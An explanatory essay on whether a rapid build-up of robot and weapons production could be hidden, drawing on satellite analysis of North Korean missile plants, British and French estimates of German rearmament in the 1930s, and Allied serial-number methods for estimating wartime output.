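# Can a Rapid Build-Up of Robot and Weapons Production Be Hidden?

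## What there is to detect in an arms build-up

An arms build-up is a large and fairly quick increase in the weapons that a state has or can make. Most build-ups depend on industrial mobilization, the rapid shift of factories, labour and materials to military production. Governments watch one another for signs of a build-up, because a state that learns of one early has time to match it, bargain over it or attack first. States therefore have a reason to hide their build-ups, and several have tried over the past century. If AI allowed a state to expand its factories, robot fleets, or output of drones or munitions very quickly, could that state keep its rivals from noticing?

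Analysts can spot a new building at a weapons factory and measure it without knowing what it is for. In July 2024, builders at North Korea's Chamjin missile factory, southwest of Pyongyang, began to tear down old halls and lay foundations for larger ones. They also added a tall, narrow, windowless annex to one renovated hall. Defense News' *Mysterious annex at North Korean missile plant has analysts puzzled* (2025) reports that John Ford of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research institute in California, used satellite pictures and shadows to calculate that the annex was about 65 metres long, 18 wide and 15 high, too low for North Korea's largest missiles to stand upright. Ford thought that workers might use it to test trucks that raise the launch tubes of anti-aircraft missiles, or perhaps to test whole missiles of some smaller type. A journalist who follows the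 country suggested a link with engines for satellite launches. Open Nuclear Network's *New Constructions Chamjin Missile Factory* also left the purpose of the new structures open.

### Four questions

An observer may know any of four separate things about a build-up: that it exists, how large it is, what it makes and what it is for. At Chamjin, observers knew that something was being built and its rough size in square metres, but could only guess what it would make.

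A factory's purpose can be unclear even when its product is fairly clear. Arms Control Wonk's *Kim Jong Un's Early Valentine's Day Present* identifies what appears to be a new assembly hall for the Hwasong-11 family of ballistic missiles at the February 11 plant, another North Korean missile factory. It describes two customers for these missiles. North Korea's own army had just received 250 launchers that carry four missiles each, which implies a demand for at least 1,000, and Russia was firing the same family of missiles at Ukraine. The hall would look the same whichever army it supplied. Purpose is even harder to determine for dual-use goods, which have both civil and military uses, because a plant that makes them may have no military customer at all.

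### Capacity, output and stock

The size of a build-up can mean its capacity, output or stock. Capacity is what a plant could make in a given time with all the supplies and staff it needs. Output is what it actually makes in that time. Stock is the number of weapons that exist at a given moment, after losses.

Suppose a plant has the space and machines to make 100 missiles a month, a capacity of 1,200 a year. Engines arrive for only 40 a month, which limits output to 480. The army began the year with 300 missiles and fired 350, so it ends the year with 300 + 480 − 350 = 430. Analysts could correctly report 1,200, 480 or 430 for the same programme, depending on whether they mean capacity, output or stock. But an analyst who measures the hall and assumes that it runs at full capacity would wrongly report 1,200 as output. The estimate ratio, the estimated quantity divided by the actual one,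 is then 1,200 / 480 = 2.5, where any ratio above 1 is an overestimate.

A good estimate ratio is possible without secret sources. Korda (2026) recalls in *Eyes in the Sky* that in 2010 Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris had estimated the American stockpile at 5,100 nuclear warheads just as the government declassified the true figure, 5,113, which gives a ratio of 0.997. But the United States publishes budgets, reports under treaties and answers freedom-of-information requests, so analysts should not expect the same accuracy when estimating the monthly output of a closed state.

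Satellite pictures are mostly evidence of production capacity, and often only of capacity that may exist in the future. Between August and November 2020, they showed the outer walls of a large factory building going up at North Korea's Kusong tank plant. Arms Control Wonk's *New Construction Activity at the Kusong Tank Plant* (2020) linked the work to a growing need for tracked missile launchers, which was a judgement about future production. At Saudi Arabia's al-Watah missile base, analysts found what looked like a plant for solid-fuel rocket engines. Arms Control Association's *Saudi Arabia Seen to Build Missile Factory* notes that they could not tell whether it was making missiles.

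Estimates of capacity also depend on several assumptions. When researchers identified a probable uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, they put its capacity at 70 to nearly 100 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. Defense News' *Images show new North Korea uranium enrichment plant, analysts say* (2025) converted this to five to ten warheads a year, assuming 10 to 20 kilograms each. But those inputs give a range of three and a half to ten. All these estimates assume that the building is full of working centrifuges.

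### The production chain and its signatures

A signature is an observable trace of an activity. The decision to build a weapon may leave none. The first traces tend to come with money, and governments can falsify those. *Long-Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) puts Germany's published military budget for 1936 at about 340 million reichsmarks and its secret one at over three billion. Larger preparations are harder to keep off the books. In *How We Would Know When China Is Preparing to Invade Taiwan* (2022), John Culver, a former CIA analyst, listed the financial signs he would expect before an invasion, including tighter controls on capital leaving China, a freeze on foreign assets and a rapid sale of Chinese assets abroad. He also argued that China would have to raise munitions production at least a year before the war, and that outsiders would notice. Culver was forecasting the preparations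 for one very large war. A state that expanded its factories with no date for a war in mind could skip most of the financial steps on his list.

Construction is the hardest stage to hide, because a large factory has to be built outdoors. *Satellite images suggest North Korea expanding missile plant, researchers say* (The Star, 2024) reports that the South Korean firm SI Analytics saw building materials, vehicles and loaded open-top freight cars at the February 11 plant and inferred that work was moving fast. Watching a building go up may still not reveal its purpose. The Institute for Science and International Security followed one new building at Russia's Yelabuga drone factory from foundation to finished roof and remained unsure what it was for.

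Next, a factory needs machine tools, which cut and shape metal. A state that has to import them leaves orders, export licences and customs entries in other countries. Once the equipment runs, it needs power and gives off heat. CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026) records generators, fuel tanks and cooling units at the finished building, all visible to outside observers. Parts and materials then have to arrive in quantity by road or rail. At the February 11 plant, the builders moved the rail loading point to make room for the new hall.

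Workers need housing, and the same plant was getting new apartment blocks. Employers also have to recruit, and Amrom Katz, a reconnaissance specialist from the RAND Corporation, collected examples of this in a 1970 paper for the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites. In 1956 he had predicted that Lockheed would advertise for staff once it had real money to build a reconnaissance satellite. In April 1958, while the Air Force was trying to classify the project above the Secret level, the company took out a full-page advertisement for engineers that named the satellite in very large type.

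Assembly happens indoors and leaves little to see outside, but the building's layout can suggest its use. The Arms Control Wonk team compared the new hall at the February 11 plant with an older one that state media had photographed from the inside during a visit by Kim. The halls were equally wide, and each had two long bays with a gap connecting them partway down. The team thought the new hall was most likely for more assembly but conceded that it might be a warehouse.

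Testing makes weapons visible again, or at least requires special structures. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Suggests Saudi Arabia Is Building Ballistic Missile Factory* identifies a horizontal engine test stand as a sign that the Saudi missiles would burn solid fuel. Stored weapons are much harder to detect. A Soviet diplomat told Katz in 1962 that his country had found a cache of German bombs at Kursk the year before, which had lain there for at least 17 years and was so large that trains needed months to remove it. This is a dinner-table story from a man arguing for disarmament, but it is plausible enough, because bombs that nobody visits need no power, parts or workers.

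### What each kind of evidence can show

Optical satellites take ordinary photographs. Korda writes that the best commercial images in 2010 had a resolution of about one metre, and that several companies now offer 25 centimetres or better, enough to see people. Imaging has also become frequent. Igor Morić of Princeton University calculates that all commercial satellites together could image every spot on Earth every few hours, as reported in Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space*. Frequency matters because the interval between images has to suit the speed of the activity, as Katz pointed out. An image every few years is enough to track a glacier but will miss a building crew that comes and goes in between.

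Cameras still cannot see through roofs. Katz observed that a photo interpreter can recognise an aluminium or sulphur plant from its shape, but light-industry halls look alike everywhere and might hold batteries, toys or machine parts. He imagined missiles in such halls, in pits that workers dug only at night. His audiences objected that a state might hide ten missiles this way but never 500. If each had, say, a 1 percent chance of discovery, the chance that all 500 would escape is 0.99 to the power of 500, about 0.7 percent. Katz replied that the chances are not independent, because a method that hides one missile may well hide them all. He was right about the mathematics, but sites hidden by the same method also share its weaknesses. China covered missile silos under construction with inflatable domes, partly to hide them, and after one analyst found the first field, others used the domes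 to find three more within a month.

Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud, which removes the cover Katz's night shift relied on. The satellite sends out radio pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes from many points along its path into one sharp image. Analysts can then compare images from different dates to detect small changes, such as the disturbance heavy vehicles leave on a road. These changes show that something drove in, but not what it carried.

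Heat-sensing satellites measure surface temperature, and a warm roof suggests that the plant beneath it is operating. The heat does not show what the plant makes, and a deeply buried plant may show little heat at the surface.

Trade and company records, including customs data, job advertisements and accounts, can reveal the supply of machines and parts long before any weapon is built. But lathes and electric motors also have many legitimate civilian uses, so buying them is not proof of weapons production.

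Intercepted communications can reveal orders, delays and plans, which are invisible from orbit. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) lists encryption, landlines and couriers as the standard defences against interception.

Human sources, people who pass on inside knowledge, can say directly what a factory is making and for what purpose. Katz complained that satellites left analysts waiting for the other side to finish a weapon and take it outdoors on a clear day, and he wanted better spies and defectors. A Burmese delegation that visited Chamjin reported in 2008 that the factory was making Scud missiles. But such sources are scarce, and each sees only part of what is happening. Some lie, and counterintelligence services catch others.

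Captured equipment, including wreckage, gives firm evidence of what a factory makes, and serial numbers can help analysts estimate how much it makes. This evidence becomes available only after someone has used, sold or lost the weapon.

Unlike satellites, inspectors can go inside buildings, but they see only the sites they are allowed to visit, when they are allowed to visit them. Gordon recounts that in the 1920s German sites often had warning of a visit, while German pilots trained in the Soviet Union, where inspectors could not go.

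The state being watched can try to defeat every one of these sources. Bruce distinguishes denial, which keeps information from the observer, from deception, which feeds the observer something misleading. At Rabta, in Libya, the operators of a chemical weapons plant staged a fire with painted scorch marks, burning tyres and ambulances. American intelligence at first reported the fire as real. In March 1990 an analyst with new training in deception worked out that the plant was intact and still producing. The deception had hidden only the plant's continued output, since observers already knew that the plant existed and what it made.

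### Detection lag and the cases nobody knows about

Detection lag is the time between an event, such as the start of production, and a rival's recognition of it. The date of the event can be uncertain. CSIS's *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon* (2025) dates the start of construction there to mid-December 2024, while Defense News dates it to mid-February 2025. The first public identification came in June 2025, so the lag was about six or four months, depending on which start date is right. Governments with their own satellites may have known sooner.

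The lag also depends on what the observer is trying to learn. In the late 1940s the Soviet Union began to build deep underground facilities, among them wartime command posts near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow. American satellites photographed these two sites, but their builders had disguised them as research centres. According to Bruce, analysts discovered their real function only in the early 1980s, by comparing ten years of pictures. Learning what the sites were for took far longer than learning that they existed. How much a lag matters depends on the stock's doubling time. A six-month lag is trivial if the stock doubles in a decade but serious if it doubles in six months.

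Past lags and estimate ratios come from a biased record, because it leaves out any concealment that nobody discovered. Historians can check an estimate only if the truth came out later, usually because a state lost a war, collapsed, opened its archives or had a defector. Bruce cites a study of 161 deceptions between 1914 and 1972, more than 90 percent of which succeeded, but the study leaves out every deception that is still undiscovered. He also cites his own review of eight major intelligence failures. Denial played a part in all eight, but he chose them because intelligence had failed, so they cannot show how often denial works.

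The watched state's behaviour also skews the record. Katz argued that American satellites had done well partly because Moscow wanted Washington to know roughly how strong it was, since a secret weapon deters nobody. A state with no such wish might build differently. His remedy, published in 1961, was an experiment with a known right answer. One team, perhaps from the Army, would secretly build a missile site within a quarter of a million square miles of the United States, and an Air Force team would try to find it. In 1970, after about a hundred briefings, he reported to the NRO that nobody had run the exercise.

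## German rearmament as Britain and France saw it, 1919–1939

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 set limits on German arms that inspectors could check. Germany could keep an army of 100,000 long-service volunteers, without tanks or a general staff, and a small navy without submarines or new battleships above 10,000 tons. It could have no military aircraft, and only factories approved by the Allies could make weapons.

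From January 1920 several hundred Allied officers, most of them French or British, worked in Germany as the Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control. They supervised the destruction of more than 30,000 guns and several million rifles, which was most of the old army's stock. They had more trouble with hidden preparations. In a general inspection that began in September 1924, they found a general staff working under another name, police who lived and trained like soldiers, short-term recruits outside the army's 100,000-man limit, and arms factories that had kept their wartime machinery. The Allies cited these breaches when they delayed by about a year their withdrawal from Cologne, which was due in January 1925. But Britain and France increasingly wanted good relations with Germany, and the Commission left in January 1927 with some disputes still open.

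The inspectors had established that Germany was breaking the treaty. The size of the force that these breaches might eventually produce depended on decisions that no German government had yet made.

### The means of secrecy

The German pilots Gordon describes trained in the Soviet Union at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, from 1925 to 1933. A tank school near Kazan followed in 1929. Neither school was much of a secret. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported German-Soviet military dealings, and a former chancellor, Philipp Scheidemann, denounced them in the German parliament. The flying school stayed open for more than another six years.

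Front companies were better at hiding rearmament. In 1922 German shipyards set up a design office in The Hague under a Dutch name, where their engineers kept up their skills by designing submarines for foreign navies. Inspectors in Germany could not see this work. The German navy commissioned its first new submarine in June 1935, eleven days after Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines.

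Civil flying was the most open cover for German rearmament. *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939* (Purves, 1966) describes how German governments of the 1920s, forbidden an air force, subsidized civil flying heavily until Germany led Europe in it. Airlines and flying clubs trained pilots and mechanics, and their orders kept the aircraft factories busy. British observers understood this well but could not agree on how many civil aircraft could become bombers or fighters. In 1934 the Air Ministry, which ran the Royal Air Force (RAF), said about 250. One member of Parliament said 1,099 in March and 1,800 in July, and Lord Rothermere's newspapers printed about 2,400. The question lost its importance within a couple of years, as military designs moved away from civil ones.

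German officials did not try very hard to conceal rearmament. In June 1933 one of them told the British air attaché in Berlin that it was useless to hide that Germany was arming in the air. When the attaché remarked on some new express mail planes, the wife of another official assumed he meant the new single-seat fighters.

Germany hid the financing of rearmament better. In 1933 the president of the central bank, Hjalmar Schacht, had several large firms found a company, the Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft or Mefo, with a capital of only one million reichsmarks. Arms makers that delivered goods drew bills on Mefo, which promised payment at a later date, instead of taking cash from the treasury. They sold the bills to their own banks, which could sell them on to the central bank at any time. With renewals, a bill could run for up to five years. The state got its weapons at once and entered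 nothing in its budget, and by 1938 it had run up about 12 billion reichsmarks of debt through these bills.

This misled people who thought they had found a natural limit on German rearmament. In April 1935 a *Manchester Guardian* correspondent wrote that Germany was finding its arms impossible to finance and that the pace was slackening, but aircraft output rose by more than 60 percent that year. Some people did see the scale of the spending. In March 1936 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told Parliament that Germany had spent the equivalent of £1.5 billion on preparing for war since Hitler came to power, far more than any published budget allowed.

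### Counting an air force

British air intelligence had just under 40 officers between the wars to cover every country in the world, according to Sebastian Cox in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Air Intelligence* (1997). They relied on attachés, diplomats, published material and the secret service. From 1935 they could also study the pattern of German military radio traffic, which helped them identify long-range units. They had almost no aerial photographs of Germany. Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, ran his own informants, including one inside the German Air Ministry. He and a colleague passed some of what they learned to Churchill.

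The Air Ministry and its critics often counted different things when they estimated German air strength. The ministry counted first-line strength, meaning aircraft organised into squadrons at operational airfields, with at least two more in reserve for each. Its critics tended to count every military aircraft, or to start their estimates from the factories. In November 1934 the ministry thought that Germany had at most 1,000 military aircraft. Allowing for reserves on the British scale, it estimated a first line of about 250. Churchill argued in January 1937 that Germany had at least 150 squadrons of twelve aircraft, or 1,800 in all. Three of each twelve were reserves, and without them the total was 1,350.

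*The Ultimate Enemy* (Wark 2010, first published in 1985) divides British intelligence on Nazi Germany into four periods. German secrecy hampered collection until 1935. A "honeymoon" followed and lasted until the autumn of 1936. Analysts were then deeply pessimistic for two years, a period Wark calls blindness. After the autumn of 1938 their confidence returned, but it was late and misplaced.

In the first period, the Air Ministry had a fair idea of what aircraft Germany had. It estimated that Germany had at least 127 aircraft fit for military use at the start of 1933 and 338 a year later. In February 1934 it estimated output at 60 aircraft a month. The tables in HyperWar Foundation's *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34*, which come from captured German records and the American bombing survey, give an average of 31 a month for 1933 and 164 for 1934. The ministry's figure was therefore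 reasonable for a month near the start of the increase. The same tables show no combat aircraft built in 1933, so either the ministry's 338 was too high or it counted as military some aircraft that the Germans recorded in other categories.

The ministry's forecasts were much worse. In June 1934 it expected Germany to have 480 first-line aircraft by the autumn of 1935 and 1,440 by 1942, but Germany had about twice that many by August 1938. In the autumn of 1934 the ministry changed its forecast to 1,300 by October 1936. Sir Edward Ellington, the head of the RAF, thought Germany could build up quickly to 2,000 if it wished, but his colleagues did not send this opinion to the Cabinet because they considered it "unduly alarming".

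Stanley Baldwin, who spoke for the government on air defence, told Parliament in November 1934 that Germany had between 600 and 1,000 military aircraft and that the French put the number at 1,100. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the RAF's official wartime history, gives 584 for December, based on German records. Baldwin also said that Britain would still have a lead of nearly 50 percent in Europe a year later, provided that Germany did not speed up its programme, which it did in January 1935.

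### Hitler's claim of parity

Germany announced its air force in March 1935. Later that month Hitler told the British ministers Sir John Simon and Anthony Eden that the new force was already as strong as the RAF.

No German strength return survives for that date, but the official history estimates an upper limit. Germany had 584 operational aircraft in December and was building about 200 aircraft of all types each month. In 1935 about 57 percent of output was combat types, which would add some 340 in three months and bring the total to about 930 before subtracting crash losses. The history concludes that the total cannot have exceeded 1,000, while the RAF had at least 3,000 including reserves. German officials then explained that Hitler had meant first-line aircraft, of which they claimed 800 to 850. Wonders of World Aviation, a British magazine of the period, estimated that the true number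 was probably below 300. Whether he meant total or first-line strength, Hitler was claiming nearly three times what he had, although both figures for actual strength are rough.

The Air Staff, who planned for the RAF, said the claim was false, but the Foreign Office and the Cabinet generally accepted it. In May Baldwin told Parliament that he had been completely wrong about the future and that his only facts came from Hitler himself. This was an odd confession, because his November forecast had carried a condition that Germany then broke. But the false number had a useful effect, because the ministers who believed it wanted to expand the RAF faster than the Air Staff did. The airmen feared that rapid growth would swamp their skilled men with novices.

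Britain's new target was about 1,500 first-line aircraft at home by March 1937. Hitler had said he wanted parity with France, and France would have about 1,500. The British therefore treated Hitler's stated aim as the upper limit of what German factories would be told to make.

### From the honeymoon to the outbreak of war

In the autumn of 1936 the Air Ministry counted 1,100 German first-line aircraft, not far below its old forecast, and a confidential German statement matched this count. The ministry warned the government that Germany would expand further, to at least 4,000. Early in 1937, however, German officers showed a visiting British air marshal what they said was their programme, with a first line of only 1,755 in September 1938. This fitted the ministry's view that Britain would stay ahead until the middle of 1938, and it badly weakened the warning. The actual German first line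 in August 1938 was 2,847.

In April 1937 Vansittart's informants reported that a much larger programme had replaced the old one. By October the ministry was forecasting 3,240 first-line aircraft for the end of 1939, which was only about 10 percent too low.

In 1938 the more alarming estimates spread. Neville Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, wrote in October that Germany was building about 1,000 aircraft a month, more than double the real number, though his air attaché disagreed with his summary. *The German Air Force* (1939), an article in a British engineering journal, said that claims of German superiority had helped shape opinion at the time of the Munich Agreement of September 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. It added that passing on information about the air force was a form of high treason in Germany, which left much room for guesswork.

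The table below gives the estimate ratios. The actual figure for output is the full-year average, so the ratio is somewhat unfair to estimates made early in a year of fast growth.

| Date of estimate | What it measured | Who made it | Estimate | Actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 1934 | Military aircraft | Air Ministry | 600–1,000 | 584 | 1.03–1.71 |
| Nov 1934 | Military aircraft | French government | 1,100 | 584 | 1.88 |
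| Spring 1935 | Military aircraft | Air Ministry | 1,375 | 1,000 at most | 1.4 or more |
| Apr 1935 | Monthly output | Foreign Office | at least 200 | 265 | 0.75 or more |
| Jul 1936 | Monthly output, as of March | *Manchester Guardian* | 250 | 426 | 0.59 |
| Early 1937 | First line in Sept 1938 | German plan shown to the RAF | 1,755 | 2,847 | 0.62 |
| Oct 1937 | First line at end of 1939 | Air Ministry | 3,240 | 3,609 | 0.90 |
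| Early 1938 | First line | General Weygand, France | 3,000 | 2,847 | 1.05 |
| May 1938 | Monthly output | Members of Parliament | 350 | 436 | 0.80 |
| Oct 1938 | Monthly output | Ambassador Henderson | 1,000 | 436 | 2.29 |
| Aug 1939 | First line | Air Ministry | 4,200 | 3,609 | 1.16 |
| Aug 1939 | Long-range bombers | Air Ministry | 1,750 | 1,180 | 1.48 |

The actual output and first-line figures come from the HyperWar Foundation, the bomber total from Purves, and the 1934 and 1935 aircraft totals from the RAF history.

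Overy (1984), in *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939*, prefers a smaller number than 3,609 for the outbreak of war. He counts 2,893 first-line combat aircraft that were serviceable, meaning fit to fly. He was answering Churchill's biographer, Martin Gilbert, who held that Churchill's long-term predictions had been right and that Germany had at least 4,300 aircraft. Gilbert's figure is 1.49 times Overy's and 1.19 times 3,609, so about half of the apparent exaggeration comes from leaving out aircraft under repair.

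### How the Industrial Intelligence Centre judged factories

Since 1931 a separate office, the Industrial Intelligence Centre under Desmond Morton, had studied how ready foreign industries were for war. For aircraft, it started with the factories and their floor space, the number of workers and shifts, and the supply of engines, machine tools and metal. This method estimated capacity, and output only indirectly.

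Members of Parliament reasoned similarly. In May 1935 one member reported a single German order for 27,000 castings of one pattern, enough for 3,000 engines (nine per engine). Others knew of at least five factories that could each finish an aircraft a day, or 120 to 125 a month in total, assuming 24 or 25 working days. This was a minimum, because it left out any factories the speakers did not know about. Actual output that year averaged 265 aircraft a month.

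In 1938 the same method gave results that were too high. Hugh Dalton, a Labour MP, said that German factories were working one shift and using about 60 percent of their floor space. Output at the time seemed to be about 350 aircraft a month, so filling the floors and adding a second shift would have given 350 / 0.6 × 2, or nearly 1,170. Another MP did predict 1,200 a month by 1940, though he may have used a different method. Actual output in 1940 averaged 902 a month, even with Germany at war. A second shift needs twice the workers and twice the aluminium, and floor space doesn't show whether either is available.

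The Centre and the Air Ministry wrote joint reports on the German aircraft industry from 1934, so they had many of the same facts about existing plants and disagreed mostly about what those facts implied. The Centre took a factory built for large output as a warning that Germany meant to use it. The Air Staff, reasoning as professional airmen, thought an air force that grew as fast as its factories allowed would have too few trained crews and spares. They assumed that competent German officers would therefore stop at about 1,500 aircraft and spend two years consolidating. When Vansittart passed on a report that German factories could make 500 aircraft a month, the Air Staff thought the figure slightly high but compatible with their own view, and then forecast German strength as if that capacity did not matter. The report was close to the truth, since output averaged 467 a month in 1937.

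Nobody was responsible for combining the two kinds of evidence, either. According to Wark's *British Military and Economic Intelligence* (1984), the Chiefs of Staff, who headed the three services, merely collected the details that the services and the Centre sent them for most of the decade. In November 1936 the Cabinet Secretary, Maurice Hankey, had the Centre's estimate of German industrial strength removed from a planning paper on war with Germany.

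### French estimates, and the count of divisions

French intelligence obtained details of the German Air Ministry's January 1934 programme, which ordered 4,021 aircraft for 1934 and 1935, probably from someone inside the ministry. Even with a source this good, anyone who treated the programme as a forecast would have underestimated production, because German factories built 5,151 aircraft of all kinds in those two years.

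The French were much less careful in estimating industrial capacity. Their General Staff told the British in late 1933 that German factories on a war footing could soon reach 2,500 aircraft a month. Purves traces the number to German output in the First World War, when aircraft were far simpler. Germany did not average 2,500 a month in any year before 1944.

The French watched the German army more closely, and their five-year forecast of its size was very good. In 1933 they expected it to be able to mobilise 60 to 70 infantry divisions by 1938, not counting a few cavalry and mechanised divisions and a large number of frontier guards. General Jodl, one of Hitler's senior staff officers, testified after the war that Germany could have raised about 55 divisions, including reserves, in the autumn of 1938. Austria, which Germany had annexed that spring, could have added seven or eight more.

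The British military attaché in Berlin, Colonel Mason-MacFarlane, estimated that Germany had about 90 divisions in 1938. He thought the arms industry could equip about 15 more each year, so he expected about 105 by the autumn of 1939. Germany mobilised exactly 105 on 1 September. The match may have been luck. Jodl's count for 1938 comes to about 63 divisions, including the Austrians, and he gave only 75 for the autumn of 1939. If Jodl was right, the attaché's figures were about 40 percent too high in both years. But the 105 included 35 divisions of over-aged or half-trained men, most of which Jodl presumably left out. Jodl also had good reason to make the army sound small, because he was on trial for planning aggressive war.

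### The Bismarck

At sea, Germany hid almost nothing except the weight of the battleship *Bismarck*. It laid down the ship at a Hamburg shipyard in 1936 and launched it in front of a crowd in February 1939. Britain and France knew that the ship existed, what it was and roughly when it would be ready. Germany declared a displacement of 35,000 tons, the limit in the naval treaties of the day. The true figure was about 41,700 tons, so the estimate ratio was 0.84.

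A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, so it depends on the hull's length, width, shape and depth below the waterline. A spectator at a launch can judge the length and width, but Germany gave a false figure for the depth, which was suspiciously shallow for such a wide hull. British naval planners noticed the odd proportions and concluded that Germany was designing its ships for the shallow approaches to the Baltic. They welcomed this explanation because a fleet built for the Baltic would be facing the Soviet Union, and because the alternative was that Germany was cheating on its naval agreement with Britain, which the Admiralty valued.

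Purves's 1966 thesis still listed the two largest battleships in the German fleet of 1939 at the false weight of 35,000 tons.

### Why the error changed sign

Reviewers of Wark's book say that Britain first badly underestimated German rearmament and then wildly overestimated it. The table supports this for output and for forecasts of strength, but not for estimates of existing strength, which were already somewhat too high in 1934.

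Part of the explanation is that German aircraft production grew unevenly. Average monthly output rose from 31 aircraft in 1933 to 265 in 1935, doubling about every eight months. Over the next two years it rose to 467, doubling about every 29 months. In 1938 it fell to 436 as factories retooled for new models. An observer who assumed steady growth in 1934 was bound to underestimate output. By 1938 observers had learned from the early years and expected growth to continue at its earlier pace, but it had just stopped.

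Observers also had less information in 1936 and 1937, as Germany tightened security and treated informers brutally. Newspapers and members of Parliament began to estimate the size of the air force from the size of the industry. This method missed a large gap between the number of aircraft built and the number in squadrons. More than half of the aircraft Germany built from 1935 to 1937 were trainers and other non-combat types, according to Purves, and crashes destroyed many of the rest. A few writers doubted the high figures. Turner, in *Figures Secret*, a January 1937 article for the *Daily Telegraph*, suspected that they were exaggerated and noted that they looked much like Russian figures.

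German deception also changed. Until 1935 the government had reason to look weak, because France might have intervened. Afterwards it wanted to frighten its neighbours, and took visitors such as the American aviator Charles Lindbergh round its aircraft factories. But the modest plan that German officers showed the RAF in early 1937 does not fit this pattern, so a change in propaganda can explain only some of the swing.

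One cause of these errors was an assumption the Air Ministry never dropped, that a proper air force keeps large reserves. In 1934 and 1935 this made its forecasts too low, because it expected Germany to hold back aircraft and pause for consolidation. In 1939 it made the estimates too high, because the ministry assumed that Germany had ample reserves behind its first line. Germany actually had fewer than 1,000 reserve aircraft, about a quarter of its first-line strength. By Purves's calculation, the ministry overestimated these reserves by 500 percent.

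Britain also misjudged the purpose of the German air force. Germany had built it for short campaigns, and it struck first at enemy airfields and military communications. The British Air Staff feared a knock-out blow, a mass attack on British cities that would force a surrender within weeks. In the spring of 1939 it calculated that German bombers could drop 700 tons a day for a fortnight. Purves puts the real capability below 500 tons.

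### Expectation or good information?

Wark argues that analysts and ministers fitted evidence to what they already believed. Purves concluded almost the opposite, that the British government and public were well informed about most aspects of German rearmament. He worked from published documents, and the main series then had a gap from June 1934 to February 1938, the years in which the forecasts failed. Wark had better sources because he could use the government's own files, though not those of the secret service. But Purves is right that Britain knew about the secret air force almost from the start, and that official counts of German aircraft were usually more accurate than the newspapers'.

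Several episodes strongly support Wark. In each, someone had contrary evidence and discounted it. The Air Ministry withheld Ellington's higher figure and welcomed a false German plan that matched its own forecast. The Admiralty invented a Baltic strategy to explain a badly disguised battleship.

The parity claim is harder for him to explain. In 1935 the Cabinet's own experts gave it a reassuring estimate, which was correct, but it chose to believe an alarming one from Hitler. Wishful thinking would have led it to believe the experts. One could reply that ministers already feared bombers and that Hitler confirmed the fear, but an explanation that covers both hope and fear is hard to disprove.

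Some of the forecasts failed simply because Germany changed its plans. Hitler's government enlarged the air programme in January 1935 and again in 1937, so an estimate that correctly described the plan in 1934 could be useless three years later. It is fair to expect intelligence services to notice such a change soon after it happens. German factories started work on the extra construction on 15 March 1937. Vansittart had forwarded his informants' reports by April, a detection lag of about a month. The Air Ministry changed its forecast in October, a lag of about seven months.

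## Estimates of enemy production in the Second World War

When war broke out in September 1939, British attachés left Berlin and German factories stopped receiving British visitors. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes how Allied analysts then estimated arms output. Some extended pre-war production figures in line with British or American experience. Others counted German divisions and worked out how much equipment each ought to have. Agents and prisoners supplied so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find one to support almost any rate of output at any plant. Analysts therefore relied on what seemed reasonable, which after Germany's quick victories in Poland and France was very high output.

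### Serial numbers on captured equipment

In early 1943 American analysts at the embassy in London tried another method, which was to estimate output from serial numbers. They began with markings from about 2,000 German tyres, which the British had collected from crashed aircraft and from captured supply dumps in North Africa. Each tyre carried its maker's name, a serial number and a two-letter code for the month and year. The code was meant to hide a tyre's age from customers, and it was fairly easy to break. Phoenix, a Hamburg firm, used the letters of FONIXHAMBURG for the twelve months, from F for January to G for December. Once the analysts could date the tyres, they could work out a maker's monthly output from how far its serial numbers had advanced.

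From a sample of only about 0.3 percent of the tyres Germany had made, they estimated output in early 1943 at 175,500 tyres a month. This was about 6 percent below the average of 186,100 a month in German records for that year. Other Allied estimates had ranged from 900,000 to 1.2 million a month, about five to six times the recorded average.

Statisticians now teach a simplified version of the method as the German tank problem. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) states its main assumption, which is that the enemy numbers its tanks in sequence starting from 1. Suppose that an observer sees *k* tanks and that the highest serial number among them is *m*. The total must be at least *m* and is probably somewhat higher. Below *m* there are *m* − *k* numbers that the observer has not seen, and they fall into *k* gaps, so the average gap is (*m* − *k*)/*k*, or *m*/*k* − 1.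 If the gap above *m* is about as large as the others, the total is

*N* ≈ *m* + *m*/*k* − 1

For example, if the Allies capture four tanks with the serial numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60, then *m* is 60, *k* is 4 and the estimate is 60 + 15 − 1 = 74.

The formula also assumes that every tank is equally likely to turn up in the sample. If so, the highest number will average *k*(*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1) over many samples, and putting this into the formula gives *N*. A single estimate can still be far off. If the true total is 74, the standard deviation of the estimates is about 15 with four tanks and about 3 with twenty.

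The chassis numbers on German tanks did not fit these assumptions. The authorities gave each manufacturer one or more bands of numbers, and each new model began at a round hundred, which often left the top of the previous hundred empty. The simple formula would therefore have overestimated production. The analysts had about 1,200 chassis numbers, mostly from captured documents such as log books and repair records, and they used the last two digits to estimate how many numbers the factories had skipped. If the factories had used every number, about a quarter of the sample would have fallen in each quarter of the hundred. For the Mark II tank, 42 percent fell in the lowest quarter and only 10 percent in the highest. Gearboxes were easier, because their numbers ran in one or two unbroken series for each type of tank. One or two new tanks were then enough to update an estimate.

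Shortly before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the army heard rumours that Germany was building large numbers of a powerful new tank, the Panther. The analysts had only two Panthers to examine, but each had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre was marked with its mould number. The highest mould number in about twenty tyres from one maker was 77, so the formula gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or about 80 moulds. British manufacturers told the analysts how many tyres a mould could make in a day. After allowing for spares, the analysts estimated that Germany had been building 270 Panthers a month in February 1944. The true figure was 276, although the method strictly estimated the tyre makers' capacity rather than tank output.

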